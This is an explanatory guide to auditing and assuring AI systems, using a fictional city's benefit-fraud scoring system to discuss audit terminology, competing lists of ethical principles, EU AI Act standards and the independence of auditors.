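# Ethical principles for auditing and assuring AI systems

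## What it means to audit or assure an AI system

An AI audit is a systematic check of an AI system, and often of the organisation that runs it, against criteria that someone has fixed in advance. It rests on evidence and ends in a conclusion that other people can use. AI assurance is the wider activity of measuring how trustworthy an AI system is, judging the results and telling others about them, by whatever method suits. Interest in both has grown as software has come to help decide who gets a job interview or how a judge treats a defendant, since the people on the receiving end usually have no way to look inside it. (Accounting firms also use AI to audit company accounts. That is a separate subject, and an "AI audit" here always means an audit of the AI.)

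An imaginary city pays benefits to residents who can't cover their living costs. Some claims contain errors, a few are fraudulent, and the city has too few investigators to check them all, so it buys a system from a software company. The system was trained on records of past investigations and gives each new claim a score. Claims with high scores go to an investigator, who may ask for papers or hold up the payment during the check. The software company is the system's provider and the city is its deployer. Most claimants don't know that the score exists. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) lists social welfare systems among the uses that the EU's AI Act treats as high-risk, understandably, since a wrong flag can leave an honest family without rent money.

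### The terms, applied to the city

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that build the most capable models, defines an evaluation as any measurement or analysis of an AI system or its operator. A data scientist at the city who measures how often flagged claims turn out to be in order is doing an evaluation, even if they only report the figure and don't set a pass mark. The paper distinguishes evaluation from verification, which means confirming that one particular claim is true, such as the software company's claim that its model never uses a claimant's nationality.

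An audit needs a requirement to check against. The international standard *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC, 2020) describes an audit as gathering relevant information about an object and judging objectively how far it meets requirements that existed before the audit started. If the city has a written rule on how often the system may wrongly flag honest claimants, the data scientist's measurement becomes part of an audit when someone collects the evidence and reports whether the system follows that rule.

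In certification, an independent body issues a statement that the system, or the way the company manages it, meets a standard. If the software company issues such a statement about its own product, ISO/IEC call it a declaration, and a buyer should not treat it as certification. Since a certificate is only as reliable as the body that issues it, certifiers can themselves be accredited, which means that an authoritative body attests that they are competent, impartial and consistent.

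This upper level is still underdeveloped for AI. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes certificates of skill in AI assurance that were already available, none of them issued by an organisation accredited by UKAS, Britain's national accreditation service. UKAS has since described a project to accredit the firms that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI.

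The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) divides assurance into measuring, evaluating and communicating, and counts audits among its methods, along with risk assessments and mathematical proofs. Other sources distinguish audit from assurance differently. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) borrows a distinction from accounting, in which an audit examines outcomes, mostly after deployment, to find what is wrong. Assurance also examines how people built the system, continues throughout the system's life and tries to improve it. ISO/IEC defines audit more broadly, to include audits of a process or a management system.

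Much of this dispute is about connotation. Kim and colleagues want a word that sounds less punitive than "audit", but they still count audits as a major element of assurance. The broader usage is safer. The choice of noun can't settle whether a given audit covers process as well as outcomes, so the auditor should state the scope.

### Who takes part

An audit involves three parties. *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), by CDEI, a British advisory body on data ethics, takes this scheme from accounting. The auditee is responsible for what is being examined, and here is the city or the software company. The auditor examines it. The third party relies on the result, and in the city's case could be the elected council, a court or the claimants.

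The third party is the reason to have an audit. Claimants can't inspect the software, and the city's word is little evidence that it works. CDEI distinguish trust, which people either have or lack, from trustworthiness, which is whether the system deserves it. People can trust a system that doesn't deserve it, or refuse one that does and lose its benefits. The auditor has to find out whether the city's system is trustworthy and explain the answer in terms that the people relying on it can follow. Besides the three parties, the accounting scheme requires a subject that different people can assess consistently, suitable criteria, enough good evidence and a conclusion.

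Auditors also sort audits by who does the checking. In a first-party audit, the organisation checks itself, as when the city's internal inspectors review how its staff use the scores. In a second-party audit, a customer or partner checks the organisation. The city, as buyer, might inspect how the software company tests its models. In a third-party audit, an outside body with no stake in the result examines the city, the company or both.

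Under ISO/IEC's definitions, an audit by an outside consultant is still first-party if the consultant acts for the city and under its control. Kim and colleagues use a less strict definition, in which an assessment is third-party when the people doing it are outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. By that definition, an assessment by another department of the same city might qualify.

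Standards also differ on how to classify regulators. ISO/IEC places regulators who protect consumers in the second-party group because they represent users' interests, while ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) lists statutory and regulatory audits as third-party. Readers therefore learn less from a report's "second-party" or "third-party" label than from knowing who controlled the auditor and who stood to gain from the verdict.

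### What an auditor can examine

The auditor could start with the data. If the city's investigators used to check one neighbourhood more closely than the rest, the records will show more fraud there, and software that learns from those records will keep sending investigators to the same streets. Or the auditor could test the model by itself, feeding it claims that differ in one respect and comparing the scores. A wider audit covers the whole system in use, including the score at which the city opens an investigation and what investigators do with a flag. The widest also covers governance: who approved the purchase, who can switch the system off, and where complaints go.

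The narrow versions cost less and are easier to repeat, but they can mislead. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) describes a test in which the American Civil Liberties Union ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's face recognition product, which wrongly matched 28 of them to mugshots. Amazon objected that the testers had used a confidence threshold of 80%, when the company recommended 99% for public safety work. The testers replied that 80% was the default setting, so police were likely to be using it. The two sides disagreed about whether to audit the same model as Amazon recommended using it or as police were likely to use it, and the latter is what matters to anyone a false match might affect.

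An audit of the city's scores alone would miss any discrimination that occurs after claims are flagged. Even if the list of flagged claims is even-handed, investigators may pursue some claimants harder than others. Many studies of hiring have a similar gap. Vecchione and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 studies of racial discrimination in employment, of which only 13 followed applicants as far as a job offer. The rest stopped at the invitation to interview, and the review found substantial further discrimination after that point.

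Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error to draw a conclusion about the whole after examining only a part. They want auditors of the leading AI companies to examine the organisation, including its security and how it makes decisions about safety, because a model can do harm inside a company even if the company never releases it.

Examining the organisation also has a weakness, because good process may not lead to good outcomes. Kim and colleagues built a method that combines interviews with everyone involved, from managers to the people affected, with a study of the data, models and test results. They tried it on a private firm's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help. They acknowledge that they assumed good process shapes good outcomes and did not try to prove it. Well-ordered governance papers at the city are therefore some evidence about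 the system, but the system still needs to be tested.

### Principles for the system and principles for the auditor

An AI audit involves two sets of ethical principles, which are easy to confuse because they share words such as "fairness" and "transparency". System principles apply to the AI and to those who run it. For example, a benefit system should treat claimants fairly, and someone should be accountable for its mistakes. Auditor principles apply to the person or firm doing the audit. ISO's guidelines list seven, including independence, due professional care and the duty to report truthfully.

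Suppose the city hires an honest auditor and asks only whether the system is "fair". The auditor finds that the system flags claimants in one district more often than elsewhere. This could be discrimination, or claims from that district could really contain more errors. Without a criterion for unfairness, the auditor can only offer an opinion, and an equally honest colleague could offer the opposite one. As the UK government put it, "without standards we have advice, not assurance". ISO wants auditors who work separately to reach similar conclusions in similar circumstances, and for that they need shared criteria as well as honesty.

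Even if the city has an excellent criterion, with an exact limit on wrongful flags, an auditor who hopes for next year's contract from the software company could skew the audit. The auditor could test a quiet month, leave out the awkward group of claimants or bury the bad result in an appendix, and still comply with the criterion as written. This worry has some basis in current practice. Brundage and colleagues report that when AI developers let outsiders use non-public information, they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment.

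The set of principles for auditors of AI is the less settled of the two. ISO wrote its seven principles for audits of management systems in general. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* reports that a new consortium in Britain is to draft a voluntary code of ethics for people who work in AI assurance.

### Where the practice came from

Auditing began with the checking of accounts. On medieval estates in Britain, an auditor listened while someone read the accounts aloud, and checked on the lord's behalf that the steward had not been careless or dishonest. Company law later made audits a duty. Under Britain's 1844 act on joint stock companies, auditors reported to the directors rather than the shareholders, and *Audit Market Investigation*, a document on the British audit market, describes the act's audit provisions as ineffective. In the United States, the Center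 for Audit Quality (2021), which represents auditors, traces the demand for audits to investors who wanted an independent check on what managers told them. That demand came before the securities laws of 1933 and 1934 made audited accounts compulsory for certain companies.

Product safety testing also began with a new technology that buyers couldn't judge for themselves. William Henry Merrill, a young electrical engineer, inspected the wiring at the 1893 world's fair in Chicago, and the fair ran without a major electrical fire, according to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*. Brady's *129 Years* reports that Merrill then opened a laboratory with $350 of equipment and signed its first test report in March 1894. The laboratory became Underwriters Laboratories, which still tests products.

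The third root, the social-science audit study, gave algorithm auditing much of its method. Researchers send landlords or employers matched people, or matched paper applications, that differ in one thing, such as a name that signals race. If the treatment differs, they have measured discrimination directly. Vecchione and colleagues trace the idea to American civic groups that worked with researchers in the 1940s and 1950s. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, date it to economists at the US housing department in the 1970s. The two accounts can both be right if the earlier work was an activist forerunner and the department's large housing tests made the method standard.

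Sandvig and colleagues proposed using audit studies to examine internet platforms. They noted a large difference from the housing studies, which estimated how common discrimination was across many landlords without focusing on any one of them. An audit of an algorithm usually examines one company's system. They also stressed that an audit study differs from a financial audit in that its subjects don't know it is happening and have not consented. According to *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* (2023), social scientists generally accept this because they judge the risk to be minimal and the benefit larger.

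AI auditing draws on two different traditions, that of accountants, who inspect a company's books by arrangement, and that of field experimenters, who arrive unannounced and see only what a customer would see. A firm that the city invites in can read the software company's code but may depend on that company's goodwill, while a journalist who studies the city's decisions from outside is independent but may never learn why a claim got its score. People from both traditions say "audit", and Vecchione and colleagues complain that the word now covers almost any empirical study of an algorithm.

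### The steps of an audit

ISO's guidelines lay out an order of work for management systems that carries over to AI with little change. For the city it would run roughly like this:

1. The client, meaning whoever asks for the audit, decides which principles matter and how much of the system to cover.
2. The client chooses an auditor with the right skills and enough independence, and settles who pays.
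3. The auditor turns each principle into criteria, and the criteria into tests.
4. The auditor and the auditee agree on what the auditor may see, and the auditor decides whether the audit is feasible on those terms.
5. The auditor reads documents, interviews staff and runs the tests. Each comparison of evidence with a criterion gives a finding.
6. The auditor weighs the findings together, reaches a conclusion and reports it, along with how much confidence the evidence allows.
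7. The auditee corrects what is wrong, someone checks that it has done so, and claimants whom the system has harmed can seek a remedy.

Auditors often have to return to earlier steps. A criterion that looked clear in step 3 may turn out to need data that the city never kept. The client must then change the criterion, pay for new data or accept that the audit will not answer the question.

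## Choosing the principles to audit against

Before anyone tests the city's benefit system, someone has to decide which principles it should meet. Public bodies and standards committees have written many lists of such principles, most of them since 2019, and the lists share the terms fairness, transparency, accountability and safety. A client who can pick any list can pick one that the system already satisfies, and an auditor who accepts that choice without question may write an honest report that assesses the system against the wrong principles. It therefore matters who wrote each list, what it requires and whether anyone has to follow it.

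### Lists from public bodies

The Committee on Standards in Public Life advised Britain's prime minister on the conduct of people in public office. In 1995, long before AI was an issue, its first report set out seven principles: selflessness, integrity, objectivity, accountability, openness, honesty and leadership. People usually call them the Nolan principles, after the judge who chaired the Committee. They apply to officials and to private firms that provide public services, so a British city could not avoid them by hiring a contractor to run its benefits office.

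In February 2020 the Committee reported on AI in the public sector and concluded that the seven principles needed no rewording, but that AI made three of them in particular harder to uphold. Openness suffered because the government told people too little about where it used AI. Most of what outsiders knew came from freedom of information requests and purchasing records, and suppliers could claim commercial confidentiality. Accountability was at risk because AI could make it hard to hold a public body responsible for a decision or to get a meaningful explanation from it. Objectivity was at risk because skewed data could entrench discrimination.

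The Committee asked every regulator to deal with AI in its own field, and asked CDEI, the advisory body on data ethics, to identify gaps and give advice. It did not want a new AI regulator, which most of its witnesses thought would overlap with Britain's existing regulators. Healthcare practitioners told the Committee they were confident about AI in medicine because medicine had an established way of testing new technology. Policing had nothing similar, and witnesses thought policing was the more typical case.

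Its first recommendation addressed the three sets of ethical principles for public-sector AI already in circulation, because public bodies could not tell how they fitted together or which to follow. Some of the other fourteen recommendations come close to being audit criteria. For example, public bodies should publish a statement of how their AI complies with the law before they deploy it, and should always tell citizens how to appeal. An auditor can check in an afternoon whether a public body published such a statement, but would need longer to establish whether it is "open".

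In September 2023 the Committee told a House of Lords inquiry that most regulators lacked the expertise and resources to respond to generative AI, and that CDEI's functions remained unclear. The Committee's advice against a new regulator, given three years earlier, had relied on capable regulators and a central body to guide them. It now doubted that Britain had either, but it did not withdraw the advice. It also warned that its evidence predated the wide use of large language models. In October 2025 the government replaced the Committee with an Ethics and Integrity Commission.

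The UK government's March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, sets out five principles for regulators to apply across all sectors: safety, security and robustness; appropriate transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. The last principle is unusual because most lists put the right to challenge a decision under another heading.

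The OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted its five AI principles in 2019 and revised them in May 2024. They are inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being; respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. The revision added privacy and the rule of law to the headings. It also added that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that threatens undue harm.

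More governments have adopted UNESCO's list of principles than any other. The 193 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in November 2021. It sets out four values and ten principles, which include sustainability, public awareness and human oversight as well as the more familiar ones. Proportionality is the most useful to an auditor because few other lists give it a heading. Under this principle, anyone who uses AI should be able to show that using it at all is justified, that the aim is legitimate, and that the method goes no further than the aim requires. A city's scoring system could be fair, secure and well documented but still fail on proportionality if the city couldn't justify using it instead of hiring two more investigators.

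An expert group appointed by the European Commission published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in 2019. The guidelines set out seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. They also discuss what to do when requirements conflict, which most lists cover only briefly.

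The 2023 risk management framework from NIST, the American standards agency, describes trustworthy AI by seven characteristics: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed. NIST treats validity as the base for the rest. This is sensible, because there is little point in asking whether officials can explain the city's scores if the scores pick out faulty claims no better than random selection would.

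The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in 2024. Its principles are human dignity and individual autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability and responsibility, equality and non-discrimination, privacy, reliability, and safe innovation. The treaty covers public authorities and private firms acting for them. For other private firms, each state chooses whether to apply the treaty's duties directly or address the risks in another way. In *AI Standards Summit Opening Plenary* (2025), a speech, the Council's deputy secretary general invited states outside the organisation to join the treaty.

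### Lists from standards committees

In 2022, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC TR 24368, a technical report on ethical and societal concerns about AI. It covers the usual themes and a few that governments tend to leave out of their headings, such as labour practices and professional responsibility. A technical report gives information and sets no requirements, so an auditor can use it as a checklist of things to consider but can't use it to judge whether a system conforms.

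ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI, requires an organisation to adopt an AI policy, assess how its systems could affect people and society, choose controls and review whether they work. An annex suggests objectives, including fairness, privacy, safety, transparency and environmental impact, but the organisation decides which to adopt. A certificate therefore shows that the organisation has an orderly way of pursuing objectives it largely set for itself, and a buyer at the city should ask to see those objectives.

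The engineering association IEEE went further in this direction with IEEE 7000 (2021), which describes a process for choosing values rather than a fixed list of them. The design team identifies the people a system will affect, finds out what they value, ranks those values and turns them into engineering requirements. This process suits a city whose claimants care most about something no international committee thought of, perhaps not having to explain a divorce to a fraud investigator. But two honest teams could consult different people and arrive at different principles for the same software. Other standards in the series each cover one topic, such as transparency (7001), privacy (7002) or algorithmic bias (7003).

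Standards bodies used to present most of this work as technical, but they now publicly accept that it also concerns rights. On 2 December 2025, at a summit in Seoul with participants from 65 countries, ISO, IEC and ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, issued a joint statement (ISO, *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit*, 2025). A summary from the American standards body ANSI, *International Standards Organizations Issue Seoul Statement on AI Standards* (2025), lists four commitments, including building "socio-technical dimensions" into standards and deepening the three bodies' understanding of how standards and human rights affect each other. The trade association techUK explains the socio-technical commitment as writing standards that reflect how people develop, deploy and experience AI in real settings. Tech.eu's *The Seoul Statement paves the way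 for European AI standards* (2025) reports that the statement also looks forward to a digital future that is "inclusive, open, sustainable, fair, safe, and secure". An auditor can't test anything against those six adjectives, but the commitments may influence what committees write next.

### Which words recur

The table compares nine lists by their headings: Nolan, the UK's five principles, OECD, UNESCO, the EU expert group, NIST, the Council of Europe treaty, ISO/IEC TR 24368 and the suggested objectives in ISO/IEC 42001. IEEE 7000 is absent because it prescribes no list. A missing heading doesn't always mean that a text ignores the subject, since several cover subjects in their detailed text without giving them a heading.

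| Demand | Lists with a heading for it | Lists without one | How the demands differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | All nine (Nolan: "openness") | None | From telling people that AI is in use to explaining a single decision |
| Accountability | All nine | None | Nolan: officials submit to scrutiny. EU group: also audits and redress |
| Fairness or non-discrimination | All nine (Nolan: "objectivity") | None | NIST: managing harmful bias. EU group: also access for disabled people and a say for those affected |
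| Safety, security or reliability | Eight | Nolan | Council of Europe: mainly reliability. OECD: also the means to override or shut down |
| Privacy | Seven | Nolan, UK | From data protection law to control over one's own information |
| Human oversight | UNESCO, EU group, Council of Europe, TR 24368 | Nolan, UK, OECD, NIST, 42001 | From a person who reviews each decision to bodies that supervise the whole system |
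| Environment | OECD, UNESCO, EU group, TR 24368, 42001 | Nolan, UK, NIST, Council of Europe | From energy use to sustainable development in general |
| Contestability and redress | UK | The other eight | Elsewhere it comes under accountability or transparency, or in a separate article |
| Whether to use AI at all | UNESCO | The other eight | UNESCO: the use must be proportionate to a legitimate aim |

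The sources agree on the principles in the top rows, but less than their shared terms suggest. "Transparency" alone could mean that the city prints a line on its claim form about automated scoring, that an official can tell a claimant why her payment stopped, or that an inspector can read the code. The city might do only one of these. NIST distinguishes some of these meanings: transparency concerns what happened in the system, explainability how the system reached a decision, and interpretability what the decision means to the user. Readers learn very little from an auditor's report that a system "meets the principle of transparency" unless the auditor specifies which meaning applies.

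The number of lists that include a principle does not show how important it is. Later drafters borrowed from earlier lists, so the nine texts are not independent. Redress has its own heading in only one of them, but it may matter most to a family that lost a month's rent because a system wrongly flagged them.

### Who has to obey

Of these texts, only the Council of Europe's treaty is binding law. It binds the states that ratify it, which must then implement it in their own rules. The OECD and UNESCO texts are recommendations. Governments that endorse them make a political promise, and a claimant can't sue the city for breaking it. The UK's five principles aren't set in statute either; they guide regulators in using their existing powers. The Nolan principles work through codes of conduct and public embarrassment, which can be effective in politics, but not reliably.

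NIST's framework and the ISO, IEC and IEEE standards are voluntary, but a contract can make them binding. If the city writes ISO/IEC 42001 into its purchase contract, the software company must follow it or be in breach. The Committee on Standards in Public Life similarly recommended that government write ethical requirements into tenders and use its buying power as a form of soft regulation.

The EU has a stronger method, and the AI Act depends on it.

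### How a standard gains legal effect under the AI Act

The AI Act states its requirements for high-risk systems in general terms. For example, a system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and its provider must judge the remaining risks acceptable. Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail. The EU has legislated for products this way since 1985. The procedure has several stages, as the European Commission explained in a letter of February 2026.

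1. The Commission asks a recognised European standards organisation to write standards for particular articles of a law.
2. A committee of experts drafts them. For AI it is Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards bodies, set up in 2021.
3. The draft goes out for comment in a public enquiry, and the national standards bodies normally then hold a formal vote.
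4. The Commission checks whether the finished standard covers what the law requires.
5. If satisfied, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Only then does it count as a harmonised standard with legal effect.

Authorities presume that a provider following a standard on that list complies with the parts of the law that the standard covers. This is called a presumption of conformity, and an authority that disagrees must show why. Providers may ignore the standard, but most will probably prefer to follow it because they would otherwise have to show by their own means that they meet the legal requirement.

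The arrangement depends on standards that are late. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver them by April 2025 in a request made in May 2023, but they missed that deadline. A presentation by the Council of the EU gives a new deadline of August 2026, the month the high-risk rules were due to apply. That date has also passed. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and cites the delay in preparing standards as one reason. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated by its research service, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in an annex to the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI inside regulated products such as lifts. The annex includes social benefits, so a European version of the city has until December 2027.

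By October 2026 one standard, EN 18286, had taken legal effect. It covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises its work, documents it and controls changes. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates its adoption to 12 July and its legal effect to 14 October. The standard addresses only Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers to have a quality management system, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced that "This standard changes everything." A software company that follows EN 18286 gains no presumption that its model is accurate or that it treats claimants without bias.

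The drafts on other subjects are further behind. The standard on risk management went out for enquiry in May 2026. According to their catalogue entries, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, on cybersecurity, is forecast to be published in January 2027, and its *prEN 18229-1*, on logging, at the end of May 2027. The Commission listed EN 18286 three months after its adoption. If it takes as long to list the logging standard, and there are no delays, providers will have about three months to adapt before the rules apply to them. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It points providers of these models to a code of practice, which gives no presumption of conformity.

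Companies already hold certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, but the Commission ruled it unsuitable for Article 17 because its aims and its definition of "risk" differ fundamentally from the Act's. In ISO's management standards, risk is the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. In the Act, it is the likelihood and severity of harm, above all to people's health, safety and rights. A lawsuit that costs the software company money is a risk in ISO's sense. A wrong flag that an honest family never contests may cost the company nothing, but it is the kind of harm the Act exists to prevent.

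### Who should settle questions of value

Engineers can measure how many honest claimants the city's system wrongly flags for each real error it catches, but their training doesn't tell them how many are tolerable. Critics worry about both ways of setting a limit. If a technical committee sets it in a standard, the committee is making a decision about people's rights. If the standard leaves the limit to the provider, the company being checked makes that decision, and an auditor can confirm only that the company followed some procedure.

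Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that studies lobbying, took the matter to the EU's ombudsman in 2025. Its argument starts from two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice. In 2016, in James Elliott Construction's case about building materials, the court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law. In March 2024 it ruled that the public has an overriding interest in seeing them, after the Commission had refused to give copies to two non-profit organisations, as Euronews (2024) reported. The group reasons that if standards are law, people should be able to see who writes them. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' employers, the clients of any consultants among them, and the minutes of committee meetings. It also complained that a few large companies dominated the work.

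The facts about secrecy are largely undisputed. CEN and CENELEC's rules restrict working documents to participating organisations. Under their code of conduct, participants who use information from outside the official minutes are not to reveal each other's identity or affiliation without consent. When the group asked the Commission for the affiliations, officials said they held no such documents. The committee's internal platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert.

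The Commission and the standards bodies gave several replies, some of them good. Drafting the standards takes detailed knowledge of how companies build AI, and many of the people who have it work for those companies. The Commission's own expert groups have strict rules against conflicts of interest, and applying them to JTC 21 would shut out every AI provider. Groups from outside industry do take part. The European Trade Union Confederation leads a task group on inclusiveness, the consumer body ANEC has experts in all the working groups, and an association of small businesses runs the group that drafts the standards on risk and quality management. The EU pays for some of this. Its grants for all standards work average €1.37 million a year to ANEC and €366,000 to the trade unions.

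Private bodies don't have the final say on the law, either. Seven Commission officials are observers on JTC 21. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems, including with the level of detail and how the standards fitted together. National governments and the European Parliament can object to a standard even after the Commission has listed it.

The evidence on who dominates the committee is poor. The Commission cites a questionnaire from March 2025 in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. But an independent may be a consultant with technology companies for clients, which is what the critics want disclosed. The results are also on a platform that requires a login, so outsiders can't check them. A head count also doesn't measure influence, because some members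 can take part more easily than others. The Commission concedes that consumer, environmental and labour groups struggle with the length and cost of the process. A large company can pay an employee to attend every meeting for three years.

The standards bodies also stress that anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, but a decision from October 2025 weakens that defence. To save time, CEN and CENELEC agreed to skip the formal vote on delayed AI standards that get a positive result at the enquiry. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they will take up any comments in the next version. They call the measure exceptional and temporary. But if a disability group spots a flaw in such a draft, the draft may gain legal effect before the flaw is corrected.

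The Commission also argued that the 2024 ruling doesn't cover minutes or membership lists, because a draft has no legal effect until the Official Journal lists the finished standard. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not convinced that the ruling settled this. In her April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she pointed out that the court took no position on documents from the drafting process. She called the issues significant because the standards are part of EU law and can affect fundamental rights.

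In her decision of 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). The Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them. She still encouraged it to press those bodies for more transparent procedures and made suggestions for doing so.

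The decision clears the Commission of mismanagement but doesn't settle whether a technical committee should decide how much unfairness the public should bear. The critics are more persuasive on that question, though their remedy would only partly help. Publishing names and minutes would show who made a value judgement without giving them a mandate to make it. It would be better for legislators or regulators to set the limits that involve rights, and for committees to specify how to measure against them. The Act allows something similar, since the Commission can write its own "common specifications" where standards fall short. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to do so, though it said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved deficient.

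Auditors should report conformity with a harmonised standard as good evidence of legal compliance. Conformity doesn't show that the value judgements in the standard are right.

### Choosing criteria for one audit

With so many texts available, the client and the auditor need an order of preference. A sensible one starts with the law, moves to the auditee's own promises, and then uses wider principles to cover what these leave out.

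A body with the authority to make the law has already done so, and the client can't waive it. For a European city, the law includes equality and data protection law, which apply today, and the AI Act's high-risk duties, which don't apply yet. An auditor working in December 2026 can't report a breach of a duty that begins in December 2027, but can report how far the system is from meeting it and label that part as preparation.

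The next source of principles is the auditee's own commitments, found in the purchase contract, the company's AI policy, the claims in its brochure and the city's public statements. Findings against these are hard to dismiss because the auditee chose the words. But this approach rewards organisations that promise little. If the software company's whole policy is that it "believes in responsible AI", no evidence could show that it has fallen short. The auditor should then report as a finding that the policy is too vague to audit against.

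The wider principles are for whatever remains. The Nolan principles are an obvious choice for a British public body, and UNESCO's proportionality principle is useful where nobody has asked whether the city needs a scoring system. The auditor should select the principles before seeing any test results, and record which ones the audit leaves out and why. Otherwise the auditor could too easily exclude a principle because the system did badly against it. Asking some claimants what worries them is an easy way to check the selection.

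This order ranks sources by authority, but a harm that no law covers may still be the worst one in the report. Each finding should name its source, so that a councillor reading in a hurry can tell whether the city broke the law, the company broke its contract, or the system fell short of a UNESCO principle that neither of them had accepted.

### When two principles conflict

Suppose the city doesn't record claimants' ethnicity because it takes privacy to mean collecting no more data than it needs. The auditor wants to know whether the system flags some ethnic groups more often than others. Privacy and fairness conflict here, because the auditor can't check this directly without the data.

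Legislators have dealt with part of this conflict. The EU's July 2026 amendments allow more organisations to process sensitive data to detect and correct bias. Providers of high-risk systems could already do so in exceptional cases. Deployers of those systems, and providers and deployers of other AI, may now do so too where it is strictly necessary and under the same safeguards. The amending regulation gives risk-scoring tools for public permits and licences as an example of where bias can exclude people. A European city may therefore be allowed to collect the data, but it still has to decide whether it should, since claimants who already fear the benefits office may not welcome a form that asks about their ethnic origin.

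The EU expert group's 2019 guidelines give good advice on trade-offs. Those responsible should identify the interests at stake, acknowledge the trade-off openly, weigh its risk to ethical principles and fundamental rights, and document the reasons for their decision. If no acceptable trade-off exists, they should not go ahead with the system in that form. The Committee on Standards in Public Life similarly recommended that a public body justify the trade-off when it uses an opaque model where a simpler one might do.

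In the city's case, the audit file would name both principles and describe the drawbacks of each option. The city could ask volunteers for the data, estimate ethnicity from neighbourhood with some error, or skip the test and accept that nobody will know the result. The file would also name the official who chose, give the reason, and set a date for reviewing the choice. That official should work for the city, because an auditor who made the choice would later be auditing their own decision.

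Composite scores are the most common way to hide a conflict between principles. If a system earns nine out of ten for privacy and two for fairness, an "ethics score" of 5.5 makes it look mediocre on both, when it protects data very well and treats some claimants badly. Averaging also gives the two principles equal weight, which probably nobody at the city decided to do.

Some apparent conflicts between principles are not real. The city may refuse to publish which facts raise a claimant's score, because cheats would learn to avoid them. That is a fair point for some facts, but a claimant can't change others, such as date of birth, without telling a new lie that the city can easily check, so publishing those would give cheats almost no help. The auditor should ask the city to justify withholding each fact, and record a conflict between openness and fraud control only where the justification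 holds.

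## Deciding who may audit and who pays

The city has its criteria and now needs someone to check the benefit system against them. The software company offers to arrange and pay for an audit by the firm it has used for years, and the report could be ready in a month. The audit firm would then be judging the customer that pays it. The offer isn't dishonest, and many industries buy their audits this way, but both the professional codes and a good field experiment give the city reason to hesitate.

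### What the codes ask of auditors

No established code was written specifically for AI audits, so auditors borrow from three older sources. The first, ISO 19011, gives guidelines for auditing management systems and applies to auditors inside and outside an organisation. Its fourth edition, published in May 2026, expands the guidance on remote auditing and keeps the same seven principles. The second, ISO/IEC 17021-1, governs bodies that certify management systems. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, builds on it for bodies that certify organisations against the AI management standard, and adds requirements on what their auditors must know about AI. The third is the code of the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA), which has the most detailed rules of the three on conflicts of interest.

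Each principle in these codes guards against a particular way for an audit to go wrong.

| Principle | Where it appears | What could happen at the city without it |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | ISO 19011, IESBA | The auditor drops an awkward finding because the company asks |
| Fair presentation | ISO 19011 | Every sentence in the report is true, but the worst result is in a footnote |
| Competence and due care | All three | An auditor who knows no statistics passes a model that the company tested on its own training data |
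| Confidentiality | All three | Claimants' records leak, and the company shows the next auditor as little as it can |
| Independence, impartiality or objectivity | All three | The auditor wants the system to pass |
| Evidence-based approach | ISO 19011 | The auditor takes a manager's word that investigators review every flag |
| Risk-based approach | ISO 19011, ISO/IEC 17021-1 | The auditor spends a week on filing and an hour on wrongful flags |
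| Openness and response to complaints | ISO/IEC 17021-1 | A claimant can't find out what a certificate covers, or whom to tell that it is wrong |
| Responsibility | ISO/IEC 17021-1 | The company blames the certifier for its own later mistakes |
| Professional behaviour | IESBA | A firm advertises expertise in AI that it doesn't have |

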